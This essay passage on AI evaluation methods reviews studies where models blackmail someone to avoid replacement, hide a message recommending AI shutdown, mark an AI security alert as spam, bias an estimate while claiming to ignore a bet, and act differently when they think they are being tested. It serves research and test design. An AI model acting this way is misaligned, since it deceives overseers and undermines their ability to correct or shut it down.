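In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put models in a fictional company where they faced replacement and could blackmail someone. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often in runs where it said the scenario was real than in runs where it said it was a test. It may have behaved better in the latter because it thought it was being tested.

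The comparison cannot establish that the model's belief about the scenario affects whether it blackmails, because the researchers did not control what the model believed. Suppose the model reasons carefully in half of all runs and hastily in the other half. When it reasons carefully, it calls the scenario a test 80% of the time and blackmails 10% of the time. When it reasons hastily, it calls the scenario a test 20% of the time and blackmails 60% of the time. Within each half, the blackmail rate is the same whether the model calls the scenario a test or real. Across all runs, the blackmail rate is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20% when the model says "test" and 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50% when it says "real". The rates differ by 30 points even though the belief has no effect in this example. A model might also decide what to do first and then describe the scenario to fit.

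Models can also be wrong about what influenced them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good or a bad cause, depending on whether the estimate was above or below a threshold. In one run, the good cause would get the money if Claude Opus 4.6 answered below 40 million. Its reasoning started at 54 million and went down step by step to 36 million, while it repeatedly said that it was ignoring the bet and giving an honest estimate. The researchers also asked the question with the bet reversed, so they could measure the bias without relying on the model's account.

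Researchers can study evaluation awareness in the same way, by telling a model in some runs, but not others, that it is being tested. When Betley and colleagues told models that a prompt was an evaluation, the models' bias fell sharply. This is better evidence of a cause than Lynch and colleagues' comparison, because the researchers decided which runs contained the statement. But the statement may also work as an instruction to be careful, and its effect could be larger or smaller than that of a suspicion the model forms by itself.

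### Changing one feature of the situation at a time

If models behave differently in tests, the rate of bad behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to the rate in use. Testers might still learn which features of a situation make bad behaviour more likely. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues took this approach in *Propensity Inference* (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the AI down, or marking a security alert about an AI as spam. They varied 12 features of the scenarios independently and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

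Six of the features were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal of its own. These included whether its goal conflicted with people's, whether it faced replacement, and whether anyone would review its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to avoid misbehaving. The researchers estimated the effect of each feature with this equation:

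log(odds of unsanctioned behaviour) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

Here b depends on the model and the scenario, and each c is the contribution of one feature. Adding a contribution to the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds. If a model misbehaves 2% of the time, the odds are 2 to 98. A feature that doubles the odds raises the rate to about 3.9%, and two such features raise it to about 7.5%.

The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. When a stated goal or a conflict clearly affected a model in a given scenario, it increased the behaviour 92% of the time. Overall, the strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of the behaviour.

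The models acted much the same whether or not the behaviour would achieve anything. That is surprising if they were weighing up consequences, since an expected-utility maximizer has no reason to hide a message when hiding it would change nothing. Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as some evidence that the models responded more to the prominent parts of the story than to the likely results. They add that their scenarios mentioned the results less prominently than the threats and conflicts, so the models may have missed them.

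Some of the behaviour was also fairly harmless. The newest Claude models in the study reacted especially strongly to conflicts, but much of this came from a scenario in which a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email, and the researchers counted these requests as unsanctioned behaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues' first scenarios usually produced no bad behaviour, so they revised them until some appeared. This can create false results. Suppose a researcher keeps rewriting a scenario with a threat in it until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because the researcher had selected the version that happened to produce the most. The team reduced this problem by testing their revisions on randomly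 chosen combinations of features and models. They still doubt how well the results apply to more natural situations, partly because some of the models wrote that they were being tested.

The study is most useful to the building company for deciding what to vary in its own tests. The company could give its agent a goal such as "keep false alarms low" and check whether the agent becomes more likely to play down a resident's report of smoke. It cannot learn from the study how often that would happen.

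### Being right every time

The company's third assumption was that an agent that answers thousands of calls needs to be right on nearly all of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to name the colour of the third letter in each word on a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that got one right also got the others right.

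The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%. They could solve every family of questions at least some of the time, so they failed because they were inconsistent, not because they lacked the skill completely.

Much of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each of four questions, and whose errors are unrelated, will get all four right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The table shows how the chance of finishing without a mistake falls further on longer tasks, again assuming that errors are unrelated.

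| Chance of getting each step right | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Real agents can do better than this because they can notice and correct mistakes. If an agent that gets 97% of its steps right also corrects 90% of its errors, its chance of finishing 100 steps without an uncorrected mistake rises from 5% to 74%. Errors may also cluster on a few kinds of question, so that the agent does well on most tasks and badly on the rest. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. An agent that has to judge from a camera image whether a corridor is full of smoke could therefore be much less reliable than you would expect from its average score.

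The exam probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) also reports significant gains on the exam over six months. But the exam may be too easy a test of agents, because each question needs only one answer and no tools. The researchers chose this format so that a wrong answer would reflect the model and not the software around it.

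### Simple tests and realistic ones

That choice shows why simple tests are useful. Bad advice from the building company's agent has far fewer possible causes on the smoke table than in a complicated simulation, where the cause could be the model, a faulty detector, a badly worded instruction or a slow connection. The company can also describe hundreds of deadly fires without putting anyone in danger.

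Simple tests are also easy to repeat, which matters for detecting rare failures. If a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/n. After 30 clean trials it could still be 10%, and after 3,000 it is probably below 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, an agent that handles a million requests would fail about 1,000 times. The calculation assumes that the requests resemble the trials and that the model behaves the same way in both.

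Failing a simple test is often more informative than passing it. If a model recommends the stairs when the table lists a 60% chance of fire there, it has failed with every relevant fact in front of it and is unlikely to do better when it has to find those facts itself. Passing shows only that the model can use facts someone else has collected.

A more realistic test would make the agent collect the facts about the fire itself. Actors could play frightened residents who contradict each other, leave out their floor number or hang up. Detectors could fail, and the fire could spread while the agent was reasoning. Jiang and Tang note that standard tests of agents typically last only 10 to 20 steps and use reliable tools, so they miss some of the rule-breaking that long tasks and failing tools lead to.

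Realism makes tests slower and more expensive, and their results harder to interpret. Wijk and colleagues spent six days and about $400,000 worth of AI computing investigating the Hugging Face incident, and still had to trust summaries they could not fully check. Giving agents real tools also creates dangers. After the break-in, OpenAI said it had slowed some research and was strengthening its security and monitoring, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

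The company could also have the agent listen to real calls and record what it would advise, while a human operator decides what to tell the resident. The agent's mistakes would not reach residents, and it would have fewer clues that it was being tested because the calls would be real. But the company would not see how residents reacted to the agent's advice, and it might have to wait years for a serious fire because most calls would be about minor incidents such as burnt toast.
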